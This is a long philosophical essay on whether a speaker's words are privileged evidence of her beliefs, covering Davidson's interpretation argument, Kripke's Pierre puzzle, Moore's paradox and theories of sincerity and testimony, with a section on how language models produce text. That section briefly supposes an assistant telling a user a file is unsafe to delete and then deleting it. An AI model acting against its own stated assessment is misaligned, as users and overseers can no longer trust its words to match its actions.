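# Whether what a speaker says is privileged evidence of what it believes

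## Belief, assertion and what it would mean for speech to be privileged

People learn much of what others believe by listening to them. A woman puts a revolver on a table and says "The gun is loaded", and the man across from her concludes that she believes the gun is loaded. Most people would consider her statement better evidence of that belief than anything else she might do, but philosophers disagree about whether it is. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003), who worked on meaning, action and the mind together, provided the basis for an argument that it is not. According to this argument, a listener can learn her belief from her words only if he can interpret the sentence and already knows something about her attitudes, and the same conditions apply to learning it from her other behaviour. The dispute now also bears on language models, computer systems that produce fluent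 statements about the world and themselves.

### From the utterance to the belief

The man's conclusion comes so quickly that its steps are easy to miss:

1. She uttered the sentence "The gun is loaded".
2. She holds that sentence true.
3. The sentence, as she uses it, means that the gun is loaded.
4. So she believes that the gun is loaded.

He heard only the first of these. Belief, in the fourth step, is the attitude of taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that it requires no reflection and implies no doubt. People believe that they have heads, for example, though they rarely think about it. Holding a sentence true, in the second step, is an attitude to a sentence, and an observer can sometimes detect it without understanding the sentence. A visitor who knows no Hungarian can watch a shopkeeper nod firmly at a remark and see that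 he accepts it without knowing what it means. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas say in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter may know that a speaker holds a sentence true without recognising which truth it is.

Each step can fail on its own. The woman may utter the sentence without holding it true, because she is rehearsing a play or lying. She may work in a furniture shop and be talking about a glue gun. Even the fourth step does not always follow from the second and third, because a person can hold a sentence true without understanding it. A student who trusts her physics textbook may believe that a sentence about gauge fields is true while having no belief about gauge fields.

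The steps also depend on one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson describes which sentences a person holds true as a "vector of two forces", namely what her words mean and what she believes. A listener who knows that the woman holds the sentence true can work out her belief if he knows what the sentence means, or its meaning if he knows her belief. He can work out neither if he knows only that she holds it true. Davidson's thought experiment of radical interpretation begins with an interpreter in this position, who knows nothing of a speaker's meanings or beliefs.

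### Assertion and sincerity

The second step, from uttering a sentence to holding it true, normally goes through assertion. Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. Someone who says "If the gun is loaded, put it down" utters the words "the gun is loaded" but leaves open whether it is. To assert something is to present it as true and, in doing so, to represent oneself as believing it. The second half of that definition comes from Max Black and from Davidson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* shows that "represent" is hard to define. Someone who asserts that there are black swans makes a claim about swans, not about her own mind. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" does in one sense represent himself as believing it, but he gives the audience no reason to think that he, the actor, believes it. The sense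 that matters for assertion is somewhere between these two.

A sincerity condition is the attitude a speaker must have for a speech act to be sincere. A sincere promise requires the intention to keep it, and a sincere assertion requires belief in what the speaker asserts. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, classed lies and insincere promises as abuses of the procedure, in which the act still takes place. Someone who lies that a gun is loaded has asserted that it is loaded, so an assertion alone does not establish that the speaker believes it.

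Speakers can also be sincere in the everyday sense, meaning roughly honest, without believing what they say, or insincere while believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes a speaker whose listener takes her for a notorious exaggerator. She tells him that Lisa danced with every guy at the party, which she thinks is false, so that he will conclude, correctly, that Lisa danced with many of them. In a double bluff, the speaker expects her listener to take her for a liar, so she tells him the truth in order to deceive him.

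Some philosophers think a rule ties assertion to belief. Under the belief norm, a speaker may assert only what she believes. Under the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996, she may assert only what she knows. Since knowing something requires believing it, a speaker who follows this norm also believes what she asserts. Jennifer Lackey argues for a third norm, which requires only good grounds for an assertion. Her example is Stella, a schoolteacher and convinced creationist who recognises that the evidence favours Darwin and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. To many readers Stella seems to do nothing wrong, but a pupil who inferred from her words that she believes this would be mistaken.

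### Moore's paradox

A puzzle that G. E. Moore raised in the 1940s is the strongest sign that assertion is more than loosely connected with belief. *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion* (Williams, 1996) quotes Moore's own example, in which a man says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but that he does not believe he did. The more familiar version is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

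The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is not a contradiction, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. A friend may say the same thing about her ("It is raining, but she doesn't believe it"), and tomorrow she may say it about herself in the past tense. It is absurd only when she asserts it about herself in the present tense. Moore explained that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it. The speaker therefore implies in the first half of the sentence that she has a belief, and says in the second half that she lacks it.

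If this explanation is right, the absurdity should disappear when the speaker is not asserting anything. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tests the paradox on language models, gives such a case. A teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she does not believe it. Her words have the Moorean form, but they make sense because reading the sentence aloud commits her only to its being on the worksheet.

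The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Moore's paradox as a reason to doubt that hearers rely only on a correlation between what people assert and what they believe. An exception to a correlation is surprising, but Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", strikes hearers as self-defeating. By contrast, if a woman carrying an umbrella says she does not believe it will rain, hearers will think she is cautious.

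The paradox concerns how a speaker represents herself, so it does not show that she believes what she asserts. A liar depends on that representation as much as an honest speaker does. For example, someone who tries to frighten a burglar by saying that her empty revolver is loaded would not add that she does not believe it is.

### Four things "privileged" can mean

The claim that speech is privileged evidence of belief can mean any of four things, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

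The strongest claim for the privilege of speech is that if a speaker is sincere and the listener understands her, there is no room for doubt that she believes what she said. Conduct rarely seems to settle what someone believes with such certainty. A woman may keep her finger off a gun's trigger because she believes the gun is loaded, or because an instructor once drilled her to treat every gun as loaded.

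Speech would be privileged in a second, more modest sense if a listener could learn what a speaker believes from her words without already knowing her other attitudes. Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1957 that people with the same belief behave differently when their other attitudes differ. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry. An observer must therefore know or assume these other things about her to infer her belief from her umbrella. Davidson's argument bears most directly on the claim that speech is privileged in this second sense.

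Thirdly, speech might be the only behaviour that can distinguish beliefs whose contents differ only slightly. The woman's careful handling of the revolver fits the belief that it is loaded, but it fits equally well the belief that it may be loaded, or that her father's old revolver is loaded, if she has not realised that this is her father's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more striking example. Galileo said that the Earth moves, but he did not say that the planet on which Davidson was born in 1917 moves, although it is the same planet. Reports of belief make equally fine distinctions. A sentence seems able to show which of the two Galileo believed, while it is hard to imagine anything he could have done with a telescope that would show this.

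The last claim is that people are presumed to be right about their own present beliefs. If the woman says "I believe the gun is loaded", her listener needs a reason to doubt that she believes it, whereas if her brother says that she believes it, the listener needs a reason to think he would know. This first-person authority covers what she believes, but she may still be quite wrong about whether the gun is loaded. It also applies to plain statements, because someone who is asked what she believes can answer "The gun is loaded" and represent herself as believing it, just as if she had begun with "I believe".

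A philosopher can accept some of the four claims and reject others. One may accept first-person authority but reject certainty, because a presumption can give way to contrary evidence. Another may hold that only a speaker's words can show whether she is thinking of something as the Earth or as Davidson's birthplace, but that a listener must know a lot about her before her words can show him this.

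### Three accounts of belief

How much weight a verbal report deserves as evidence also depends on what a belief is. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, say that people commonly take beliefs to be unified by their role in producing intentional action, and philosophers give different accounts of what plays that role.

Representationalists hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind and available for reasoning and planning. On Jerry Fodor's version, it is a sentence in an internal language of thought. When someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and mentions it to his daughter a week later, the stored representation helps to cause the remark. On this view, a verbal report is an effect of the belief, and its value as evidence depends on the process that leads from the belief to the words. Lying interferes with that process, and fragmentation might too. On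 some models, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe, a mind keeps its beliefs in separate fragments, and a change in one need not reach the others. If so, a person's answer could draw on one fragment and her conduct on another. Representationalists can also hope, at least in principle, to check a report by examining the speaker's internal representations.

For dispositionalists, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. The relevant dispositions include assenting to it, feeling surprise on discovering that it is false, drawing conclusions from it and relying on it in one's plans. A report displays only part of the belief, so a dispositionalist who hears "The gun is loaded" will want to know whether the speaker has the other dispositions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conditions on the disposition to assent: the person must understand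 the language, wish to reveal her true opinion and be physically able to speak. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason to keep quiet. Recent dispositionalists count his private disapproval and silent inner speech as showing the belief, so his public silence is very weak evidence against it.

For interpretationists, having a belief consists in behaving, overall, in a way that an interpreter can best make sense of by attributing that belief. Daniel Dennett's test is whether the attribution reveals a pattern that helps to predict what the creature will do. For example, a woman's boarded windows, phone calls and stockpiled provisions form a pattern once we suppose that she expects a hurricane. Davidson puts the interpretation of speech at the centre, but the interpreter has to fit utterances together with the speaker's other behaviour and surroundings. A speaker's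 report of a belief is therefore only part of the evidence, and an interpreter may reject it if it conflicts with the best overall reading. Both philosophers accept that two incompatible readings can sometimes fit all the behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about the belief for a report to get right.

The choice of an account of belief affects which things can have beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that much of the older literature attributed beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on a strongly dispositional view or in a derivative sense. They suggest that language models might qualify under a wider range of theories if their inner representations turn out to be complex enough.

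### How language models produce text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A program selects one, often partly at random, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so the same question can get different answers. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the values so that the network gives a higher probability to whichever token came next in an enormous body of writing, which includes honest testimony, fiction, jokes and lies. After this stage alone, the network may continue "The gun is loaded" as a police statement or as a scene from a thriller, depending on the text that came before.

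Developers usually then train the network to answer as an assistant. They give it examples of good replies, then reinforce replies that score well with human raters, other models or automatic checks. The resulting system answers in the first person and uses phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure". Each score is for the reply itself, and a rater who approves of "I'm not sure" cannot directly observe any attitude behind it.

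Many assistants also operate software tools. The model writes a command in a fixed format, such as a search query or an instruction to delete a file. A surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The same network thus produces both answers and commands, one token at a time. An assistant may tell a user that a file is not safe to delete, and a few lines later issue the command that deletes it.

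## The view that sincere speech gives sure access to belief

The sure-access view is that a sincere statement, once understood, establishes what the speaker believes. Suppose a woman tells a man, "The gun is loaded." He knows that she is not lying, joking or rehearsing a play, and that by "gun" she means the revolver on the table. He may still doubt that it is loaded, since she may have forgotten that she emptied it. But if he doubts that she believes it is loaded, he seems to be overlooking something he already knows about her.

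However carefully a woman handles a gun, an observer can always suppose that she does so out of habit, not because she believes it is loaded. Defenders of the view can also appeal to ordinary practice. Someone who wants to know what a friend thinks of a plan asks her, and if he is satisfied that her answer is honest, he does not look for more evidence. The arguments for the view come from several philosophers, some of whom were mainly working on other problems, such as how names refer or what makes a language the language of a particular community.

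### Kripke's disquotational principle

In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) states a principle he thinks people rely on whenever they report one another's beliefs. The principle is that if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "London is pretty", then she believes that London is pretty. The same goes for other English sentences, and a similar principle covers assertion. Kripke calls the principle disquotational because the sentence appears first inside quotation marks, as something the speaker accepts, and then outside them, as what she believes.

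The sentence must be free of ambiguity and of words like "you", whose reference shifts. Someone who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that whoever reads the report is wonderful. The other qualifications concern the speaker. A normal speaker uses the words in the standard way, and so means by the sentence what other speakers mean. This excludes a learner who thinks that "pretty" means "large", but it requires little knowledge. Kripke points out that most people who use the name "Cicero" could say little more about him than that he was a famous Roman orator, and they still use it as a name for Cicero. It is less clear whether the student who accepts her textbook's sentence about gauge fields counts as normal.

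"On reflection" excludes slips, as when someone agrees to a sentence full of negatives before working out what it means. "Sincerely" excludes lying, acting, irony and the like. Kripke expected that an astute reader might find a qualification he had missed, and *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* adds the condition that the speaker assents under normal circumstances. But Kripke thought the principle was self-evident when taken as he intended it.

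The principle seems self-evident in large part because of the word "sincerely". If an assertion is sincere only when the speaker believes it, the principle is true by definition. Kripke avoids this definition by listing what sincerity excludes, but the first item on his list is lying, and a listener can hardly rule out a lie without some view of what the speaker believes. The principle may still be true, but how certain it can make a listener depends on what the listener has already found out.

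Kripke also gives a stronger form of the principle, on which a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent sincerely and reflectively to a sentence if and only if she believes what it means. An observer can then infer from her failure to assent that she lacks the belief. Reticence includes shyness, secrecy and the wish not to offend. A Muscovite who kept quiet about Stalin's purges in 1937 was reticent, so no one can use the stronger principle to infer from his silence that he approved of them.

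### The case of Pierre

To apply the principle to speakers of other languages, Kripke assumes that each language has its own version, and adds a principle of translation, which says that any translation of a true sentence is also true. When Pierre sincerely assents to "Dieu existe", the French version gives "Pierre croit que Dieu existe", and translation gives "Pierre believes that God exists". Kripke credits W. V. Quine with the observation that a listener who takes another English speaker's words at face value is also tacitly translating them, into the same words of his own.

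Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French, and says "Londres est jolie" based on what he has heard about London. Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating it into French. He now assents to "London is not pretty". He has not realised that London is the city he calls "Londres", and he does not take back what he said in French. He is sincere, has reflected, and speaks both languages normally. The principles of disquotation and translation then imply that he believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty.

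Kripke considers four ways to describe him and finds all of them unsatisfactory:

- Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty. But he has not changed his mind about anything, and he repeats with vigour everything he ever said in French.
- He does not believe that London is not pretty. But apart from his French past he is just like his neighbours, who do believe it. If an electric shock wiped out his memories of France, everyone would agree that he believed it too, and losing memories cannot give a person a new belief.
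- He believes neither. This combines the difficulties of the first two answers.
- He believes both. Then he has contradictory beliefs, though he may be a leading logician and no amount of logic would show him his mistake. What he lacks is a piece of information.

Under the stronger principle, whoever reports Pierre's beliefs is also led into contradiction. Suppose Pierre merely declines to assent to "London is pretty" because he has seen too little of the city to judge. The reporter must then say both that Pierre believes London is pretty, because he assents to the French sentence, and that he does not believe it, because he withholds assent from the English one.

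Kripke offers no solution, but he holds that a form of the puzzle arises within English alone, so the translation of "Londres" cannot be its only source. In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1981) concludes from the case that one simple analysis of belief sentences is wrong. He adds that the analysis would fail anyway because it requires believers to know the essences of things, which they do not.

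Pierre is a problem for the sure-access view because his listeners have everything the view requires and still cannot say whether he believes that London is pretty. Watching his behavior would not obviously help. If he saved up for a holiday in "Londres" while complaining about the streets of London, his conduct would be as divided as his speech. His listeners can accurately say, from his words, that he thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not, but Kripke insists that this leaves the original question unanswered. A defender of sure access can accept that and claim only that sincere speech establishes that the speaker has some belief, though identifying that belief may take care and further facts about him.

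### Expressing a belief and reporting one

John Searle, who developed Austin's theory of speech acts, tied assertion to belief more directly. On his account, someone who performs a speech act with a certain content also expresses an attitude with that content. A woman who asserts that the gun is loaded expresses the belief that it is loaded, and her assertion is sincere only if she has that belief. This appeals to a defender of sure access because a listener who understands what she asserted seems to need no further inference to know which belief she is expressing.

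In the everyday sense of the word, someone who "expresses" grief usually feels it. Searle uses "express" in a weaker sense, in which a liar expresses a belief she does not have. On his account, then, a listener can learn from what a speaker says which belief she has if she is sincere. This is useful because it identifies the belief as precisely as the sentence does, but the listener still has to find out whether she is sincere.

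Sydney Shoemaker made a bolder claim about people's reports of their own states of mind. Davidson (2001) quotes it in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* from Shoemaker's *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity* (1963). According to Shoemaker, reports of thoughts are among the statements that are incorrigible, meaning that if a person sincerely asserts one, it makes no sense to suppose that he is mistaken, and nothing could count as showing that he is. This goes beyond the definition of sincerity, which implies only that someone who sincerely says "I believe that the gun is loaded" thinks she has this belief. Shoemaker's principle guarantees that she does have it.

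Davidson notes that Shoemaker was mainly concerned with sensations such as pain, where the principle is more plausible. He argues that beliefs are dispositions that show themselves in various ways and over time, so other people's evidence can sometimes overturn what a person says about her own beliefs. For example, a woman may sincerely say she trusts her brother, yet check everything he tells her, year after year.

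Davidson also objects that Shoemaker's principle is hard to apply. It grants special authority to a class of utterances, but no grammatical feature identifies the class. A listener must already have interpreted an utterance as a report of the speaker's own state before he can give it that authority, and by then the principle only restates that such reports deserve it. Davidson defends a weaker presumption in the speaker's favour, which he traces to how listeners interpret speech.

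One can hold the sure-access view without accepting Shoemaker's principle. A woman who says only "The gun is loaded" makes no claim about her own mind that could be mistaken. If she is sincere, she believes that the gun is loaded, even if she has never considered what she believes.

### Lewis's convention of truthfulness

So far the listener has no reason to think that any particular speaker is sincere, but Lewis's "Languages and Language" (1975) suggests one. Lewis treated a language as an abstract assignment of meanings to sentences, and asked what it is for a population to use one language rather than another. His answer, which *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes, is that its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. A speaker of English is trusting if she believes what she hears, and truthful if she tries never to utter English sentences that are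 not true, which she can do only by keeping to sentences she believes.

Driving on the right is a convention in Lewis's sense. Everyone does it and believes that the others do, and this belief gives each driver a reason to do the same. People would rather that everyone conformed than that nearly everyone did. Driving on the left would have worked as well. All of this is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the same conditions for truthfulness and trust in a language, with other possible languages as the alternatives. English speakers keep to English, and tell the truth in it, because others expect them to and because they share an interest in communicating.

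If Lewis is right, sincerity is the normal case because using a shared language depends on it. A population that did not generally try to speak the truth in English would not be using English at all, so no one in it could lie in English either. Schwarz explains in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis at first required only truthfulness and added trust later. The addition makes little difference to what a listener can learn about belief. Schwarz points out in *Trust and Dyadic Conventions* that anyone who takes part in a convention of truthfulness already expects others to say "it's raining" only when they believe it. Trust then leads the listener to conclude, from the speaker's belief, that it is raining.

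A convention of truthfulness gives the listener a presumption of sincerity, but a speaker can still lie on any given occasion. The convention also consists partly of beliefs. An observer who did not yet know what the members of a population believe could not establish that they have the convention, so he could not use it to discover their beliefs for the first time. Kirk-Giannini (2019) raises a difficulty about meaning, arguing in *On the Plurality of Tongues* that facts about convention cannot distinguish between languages that yield the same predictions about when speakers will produce utterances. Davidson denied that there could be a convention of sincerity at all.

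### Accepting what people say without checking

Tyler Burge argued in "Content Preservation" (1993) that listeners do not have to establish a speaker's sincerity before accepting what the speaker says. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2018) explains his Acceptance Principle, under which people may accept any proposition that they find intelligible and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. The principle opposes a tradition, usually traced to David Hume, that requires listeners to have positive grounds for thinking a speaker honest and competent.

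Burge compares understanding speech to using memory. Someone halfway through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier steps available, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of the proof's premises. According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge thinks that the processes by which people understand speech are preservative in the same way. They carry a content from one person to another and add nothing to its justification. Burge held that the entitlement to accept what one hears rests on reason alone, because an intelligible message presented as true comes, other things being equal, from a rational source, and reason aims at truth. Graham raises three doubts about this argument.

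Even if the principle is correct, it entitles the listener to believe that the gun is loaded, not that the woman believes it is. Stella, the creationist schoolteacher, does not believe what she tells her pupils about evolution, but they may still be entitled to accept it. The principle applies directly to a speaker's belief only when she presents it as true that she has that belief, by saying "I believe that the gun is loaded". The listener may then accept that she does, unless he has better reason to doubt it. He must also recognise that she is presenting something as true, and not reading from a worksheet as Robin was.

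Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) gives the speaker a larger role. If a man reads in a woman's diary that a gun is loaded, he can treat the entry as evidence, as he might treat an empty cartridge box. If she tells him that the gun is loaded, he can believe her, which Moran distinguishes from merely believing the statement. Following Angus Ross, Moran argues that telling gives a listener a reason different in kind from ordinary evidence. The speaker freely assures the listener that something is true and takes responsibility for its being so, and the listener has a right to complain if it turns out to be false.

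Moran uses this to fill a gap in Paul Grice's theory of meaning. On that theory, a speaker who tells a listener something intends him to believe it partly because he recognises this intention. But the mere fact that she wants him to believe it seems a poor reason to do so. Moran answers that by making her intention plain, the speaker openly accepts responsibility for what she says, and so makes her utterance a reason to believe it.

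This distinguishes speech from careful handling of a revolver, since the woman can give the man her word only by telling him. But it mostly leaves aside whether speech is privileged evidence of belief. An assurance is a reason to believe that the gun is loaded, whereas the sure-access view concerns what the speaker believes. Moran also denies that an assurance works as evidence, so he can hardly be showing that it is the best evidence. A liar also gives her word, and people hold her responsible for it even though she doesn't believe what she said.

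A listener might reason that people seldom vouch for what they think is false, particularly if they will be blamed for it later. This inference is often good, but it treats the assurance as ordinary evidence of belief and relies on assumptions about what the speaker wants and fears. In *The Importance of Sincerity*, Putriningrum makes a related objection to Moran, arguing that even if the listener's reason is that the speaker stands by what she says, her assurance is weak on its own, and that Moran is too optimistic about what sincerity gives a listener access to.

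### What the view needs

Davidson agrees that if a listener knows that a speaker holds a sentence true, and knows what the speaker means by it, then the listener knows what the speaker believes. The dispute is about how a listener comes to know these two things.

The view therefore works only if the listener can tell that the woman is sincere and what her sentence means as she uses it. To learn what she believes from her words, without relying on the rest of her behaviour, he must be able to tell both before he has worked out what she believes and wants in some other way.

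## The argument that speech and other behaviour are evidence of the same kind

Davidson's work gives reasons to think that the man cannot do this. According to Davidson, he must make assumptions about what else the woman believes and wants before he can find out whether she holds "The gun is loaded" true or what she means by it. He relies on the same sort of assumptions when he watches how she handles the gun. The symmetry view is that speech and other behaviour are both evidence of belief only when combined with assumptions about the agent's other attitudes.

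Davidson's argument is spread across three essays. Most of it is in "Thought and Talk" (1975), translated into Portuguese as "Pensamento e fala" (Davidson, 2013). The rest is in "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) and "Rational Animals" (1982).

### The argument in steps

1. A listener can learn a speaker's belief from what she says only if he knows that she holds the sentence true and knows what it means as she uses it.
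2. To know from her utterance that she holds the sentence true, he must know or assume a good deal about her desires and beliefs.
3. She holds the sentence true because of what she takes it to mean and what she believes, so he must assume something about her beliefs to work out what it means.
4. Her utterance therefore shows him what she believes only together with assumptions about her other attitudes.
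5. Her other behaviour also shows him what she believes only together with assumptions about her other attitudes.
6. Speech and other behaviour are therefore evidence of belief in the same way.

Davidson states the second step almost word for word. He also states the third step's two factors and the fifth step's claim that conduct depends on both belief and desire. The first step is partly reconstruction, because Davidson says that knowing these two things is enough for a listener, not that the listener needs both. A listener can learn something from words he does not understand. For example, a shout in a foreign language may lead him to think the speaker has seen something dangerous, but he is then treating the shout like any other behaviour.

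The fourth and sixth steps are also reconstructions. Davidson used the same premises mainly to argue that a theory of interpretation must be part of a wider theory of action and thought, and then to argue that thought requires language. He also held that speech lets us draw distinctions between beliefs that we can't draw from other behaviour. Someone can therefore accept everything he says about evidence and still think that speech is special in some other way.

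### How a listener can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true

Orders and questions, like assertions, give a listener clues about which sentences a speaker holds true. Davidson points out that someone who gives an order usually thinks that a closely related sentence is false, and that someone who asks a question usually does not know whether a certain sentence is true. A man who says "Shut the door" probably thinks that "The door is shut" is false. But a teacher who asks a pupil whether 91 is prime already knows the answer. To draw the right conclusion, the listener must know what the speaker is trying to do.

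To infer a belief from an assertion, as from other behaviour, a listener needs to know what the speaker wants. Davidson says that a speaker normally thinks her sentence is true if her purpose is to inform someone or to make an honest assertion. Suppose a woman with a revolver wants to stop a man from picking it up carelessly, and expects him to take her at her word. He can then conclude that she holds "The gun is loaded" true. If she wants to frighten him out of the house, he cannot conclude this, even if she says the same words in the same voice. Davidson concludes that the listener needs to know much about a speaker's desires and beliefs, but does not yet need to know what her words mean.

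A defender of the sure-access view could object that the man does not need to know all this about the woman, only that she is sincere. But what he learns from her sincerity depends on what "sincere" means, and this leads to a dilemma that Davidson does not set out.

If being sincere means saying what one believes, the inference from sincerity to belief is trivial, and so is Kripke's principle. The man cannot know that the woman is sincere until he knows that she believes the gun is loaded. If being sincere means not intending to deceive, he may be able to find out that she is sincere without knowing whether she believes this, but she may be sincere and not believe it. Stella, the creationist teacher, does not seem to be deceiving her pupils when she gives them the best-supported account of human origins, though she does not believe it. On this definition, the man also has to know what the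 woman intends, and an intention is one of her attitudes.

The defender could better define a sincere speaker as one who is trying to say what she believes. On this definition the inference is a good one, because people are usually right about what they believe and usually choose suitable words, but it is not trivial, because people can try and fail. The man still has to find out what she is trying to do, and she may be wrong about what she believes, like the woman who says she trusts her brother but checks everything he tells her.

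People judge a speaker's sincerity from her face and voice, and from how reliable she has been in the past, but these judgements depend on other evidence of what speakers believe. A steady voice is a sign of honesty only if honest speakers have steadier voices than liars, and people can find that out only by comparing voices with beliefs they have identified in another way. Judging someone's past reliability requires similar comparisons. If a friend has always told a man the truth about her plans, he knows this partly because he has seen her carry them out.

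Listeners rarely make such comparisons before they believe someone. They usually presume that the speaker is sincere, and Lewis's convention of truthfulness may explain why they are right to. But this is still a presumption about what the speaker believes and wants, and observers make similar presumptions about conduct. A man who sees a stranger take an umbrella from a stand presumes, without asking for evidence, that she would rather stay dry.

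### Why no sign could guarantee sincerity

A listener would not have to think about a speaker's purposes if English had a word or gesture that people could use only when asserting something sincerely. Davidson argues that there could be no such sign, because once people understand a sentence, they can use it for almost any purpose beyond language itself. He calls this the autonomy of meaning. Someone may say "Snow is white" to teach a child, or say it scornfully to mock a person who has just said it. The words mean the same in both cases, so a listener who knows only what they mean does not know why the speaker is using them.

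Davidson considers a tribe whose members use words only to make honest assertions. He thinks they could have a language, provided that their sentences could also serve other purposes. But he thinks no such tribe could exist in practice, because anyone who knows when other people count her sentences as true will notice that she can also use them to lie, tease or tell stories.

Suppose people agreed to raise their right hand whenever they made a sincere assertion. Liars would raise theirs too, since they want to be believed, and an actor playing an honest man would raise his on stage. The raised hand would soon show only that a speaker was presenting himself as sincere, which he already does by making an assertion. In some countries, witnesses in court raise their hands to take an oath, and the oath probably makes them more truthful, but largely because they want to avoid punishment for perjury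 or because they take oaths seriously. A listener who trusts them more because of the oath is relying on assumptions about what they want.

Jonathan Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, quotes Davidson's claim that no form of speech can serve only one purpose, such as assertion, "solely by dint of its conventional meaning". Bennett thinks this is clearly right. But he disagrees with Davidson's broader view of convention in "Communication and Convention", an essay mostly about Lewis. Davidson doubts there that conventions do much to explain how people communicate, because listeners so often depart from what they expected words to mean.

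Bennett's example is the word "connive", which originally meant to pretend not to notice something. A listener who expects this meaning hears someone call N "a conniving swine", although nobody has suggested that N ignored anything. The listener immediately understands that the speaker means N is a schemer. Davidson holds that this adjustment follows no rule that both people knew beforehand. Bennett answers that different listeners tend to make the same adjustments without consulting one another, which suggests that they share rules they are not aware of. He accepts that the exchange over "connive" is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because the listener thinks the speaker has made a mistake and the speaker does not. But he thinks Lewis's account fits much other ordinary talk.

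Bennett makes a similar complaint about *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, a later paper in which Davidson says that what a speaker and listener share when communication succeeds is not a language governed by conventions known in advance. Bennett replies that knowing such conventions may not be enough to understand everything people say, but may still be an important part of how people understand each other.

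If Bennett is right, the man can rely on convention for much of what "The gun is loaded" means. The third step of the argument is then easier in practice, because two speakers of English seldom have to work out each other's meanings from nothing. Convention does not help him with the second step, because he also wants to know whether the woman holds the sentence true, and no convention could settle that.

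### The ketch and the yawl

Even when two people speak the same language, the listener sometimes has to decide whether the speaker is using a word in an unusual sense or has a mistaken belief. Ketches and yawls are both sailing boats with two masts, the smaller one towards the stern, but the smaller mast is in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a man's companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl."

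The companion is not joking, and he believes his sentence is true. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, in which case he means the same thing by "yawl" as the man does, but has a false belief about the boat. Or he may use "yawl" for boats that others call ketches, and be right about the boat. His sentence fits both explanations equally well.

If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, the man will probably conclude that the companion uses the word differently. If the companion has the sun in his eyes, or once wrote a book on the classification of yachts, he is more likely to have made a mistake about the mast. To work out what his companion means by the word, the man considers what the companion could see and is likely to know, so he has to make assumptions about the companion's beliefs.

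The man could ask his companion where the smaller mast is. If the companion answers "In front of the rudder post", this supports the view that he uses "yawl" unusually, but only if both men mean the same thing by "rudder post". The man could also ask his companion to draw the boat. The drawing might show where the companion thinks the mast is, but only if he wants to draw it accurately and can. In each case the new evidence helps because the man assumes something else about his companion.

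People usually understand a remark at once, without conscious reasoning of this kind, as Davidson accepts. But he thinks that they must still get from the sounds to the meaning somehow, often correcting slips of the tongue and wrong names without noticing. Listeners who reason explicitly about a ketch rely on the same kind of evidence that they ordinarily use without effort.

### What an observer needs in order to learn from conduct

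The argument also depends on a claim about behaviour. In "Rational Animals", Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up into the oak. Malcolm says that an onlooker would rightly conclude that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson doubts, for other reasons, that dogs have beliefs, but he notes that an onlooker who draws this conclusion must also suppose that the dog wants to catch the cat and barks because it cannot follow.

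The same is true of human actions. Davidson says that whenever one set of beliefs and desires makes sense of an action, someone can always find a quite different set that does so just as well. A man might raise his arm because he wants to attract a friend's attention and believes that raising it will do so. He might equally raise it to stretch, or because he wants to stop a taxi that he believes is coming.

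An observer must also know how the agent sees what she is doing. If someone offers a man an apple and a pear, and he takes the apple, he may prefer apples. But Davidson suggests that he may instead prefer whatever is on his left, or whatever is red, or the fruit he saw first, or the one he thinks cost more. Repeated tests with different fruit in different positions can make some of these explanations less likely. The yawl example raises a similar difficulty, because a listener may know that a speaker accepts a sentence without knowing what he takes it to mean.

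### Ramsey's method for separating belief from desire

If every choice depends on both a belief and a desire, an observer needs a way to separate the two. The British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey found one in the 1920s. As Davidson explains, Ramsey was trying to provide a foundation for the concept of probability, but his method also lets someone who knows only a person's preferences work out how strongly she believes various things and how much she wants them.

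The method starts by finding a belief whose strength the observer can fix before he knows how much she wants anything. Suppose a woman prefers a case of wine to a book, and does not care in itself how a coin lands. The observer offers her a choice between two bets:

- wine if the coin lands heads, and the book if it lands tails;
- wine if the coin lands tails, and the book if it lands heads.

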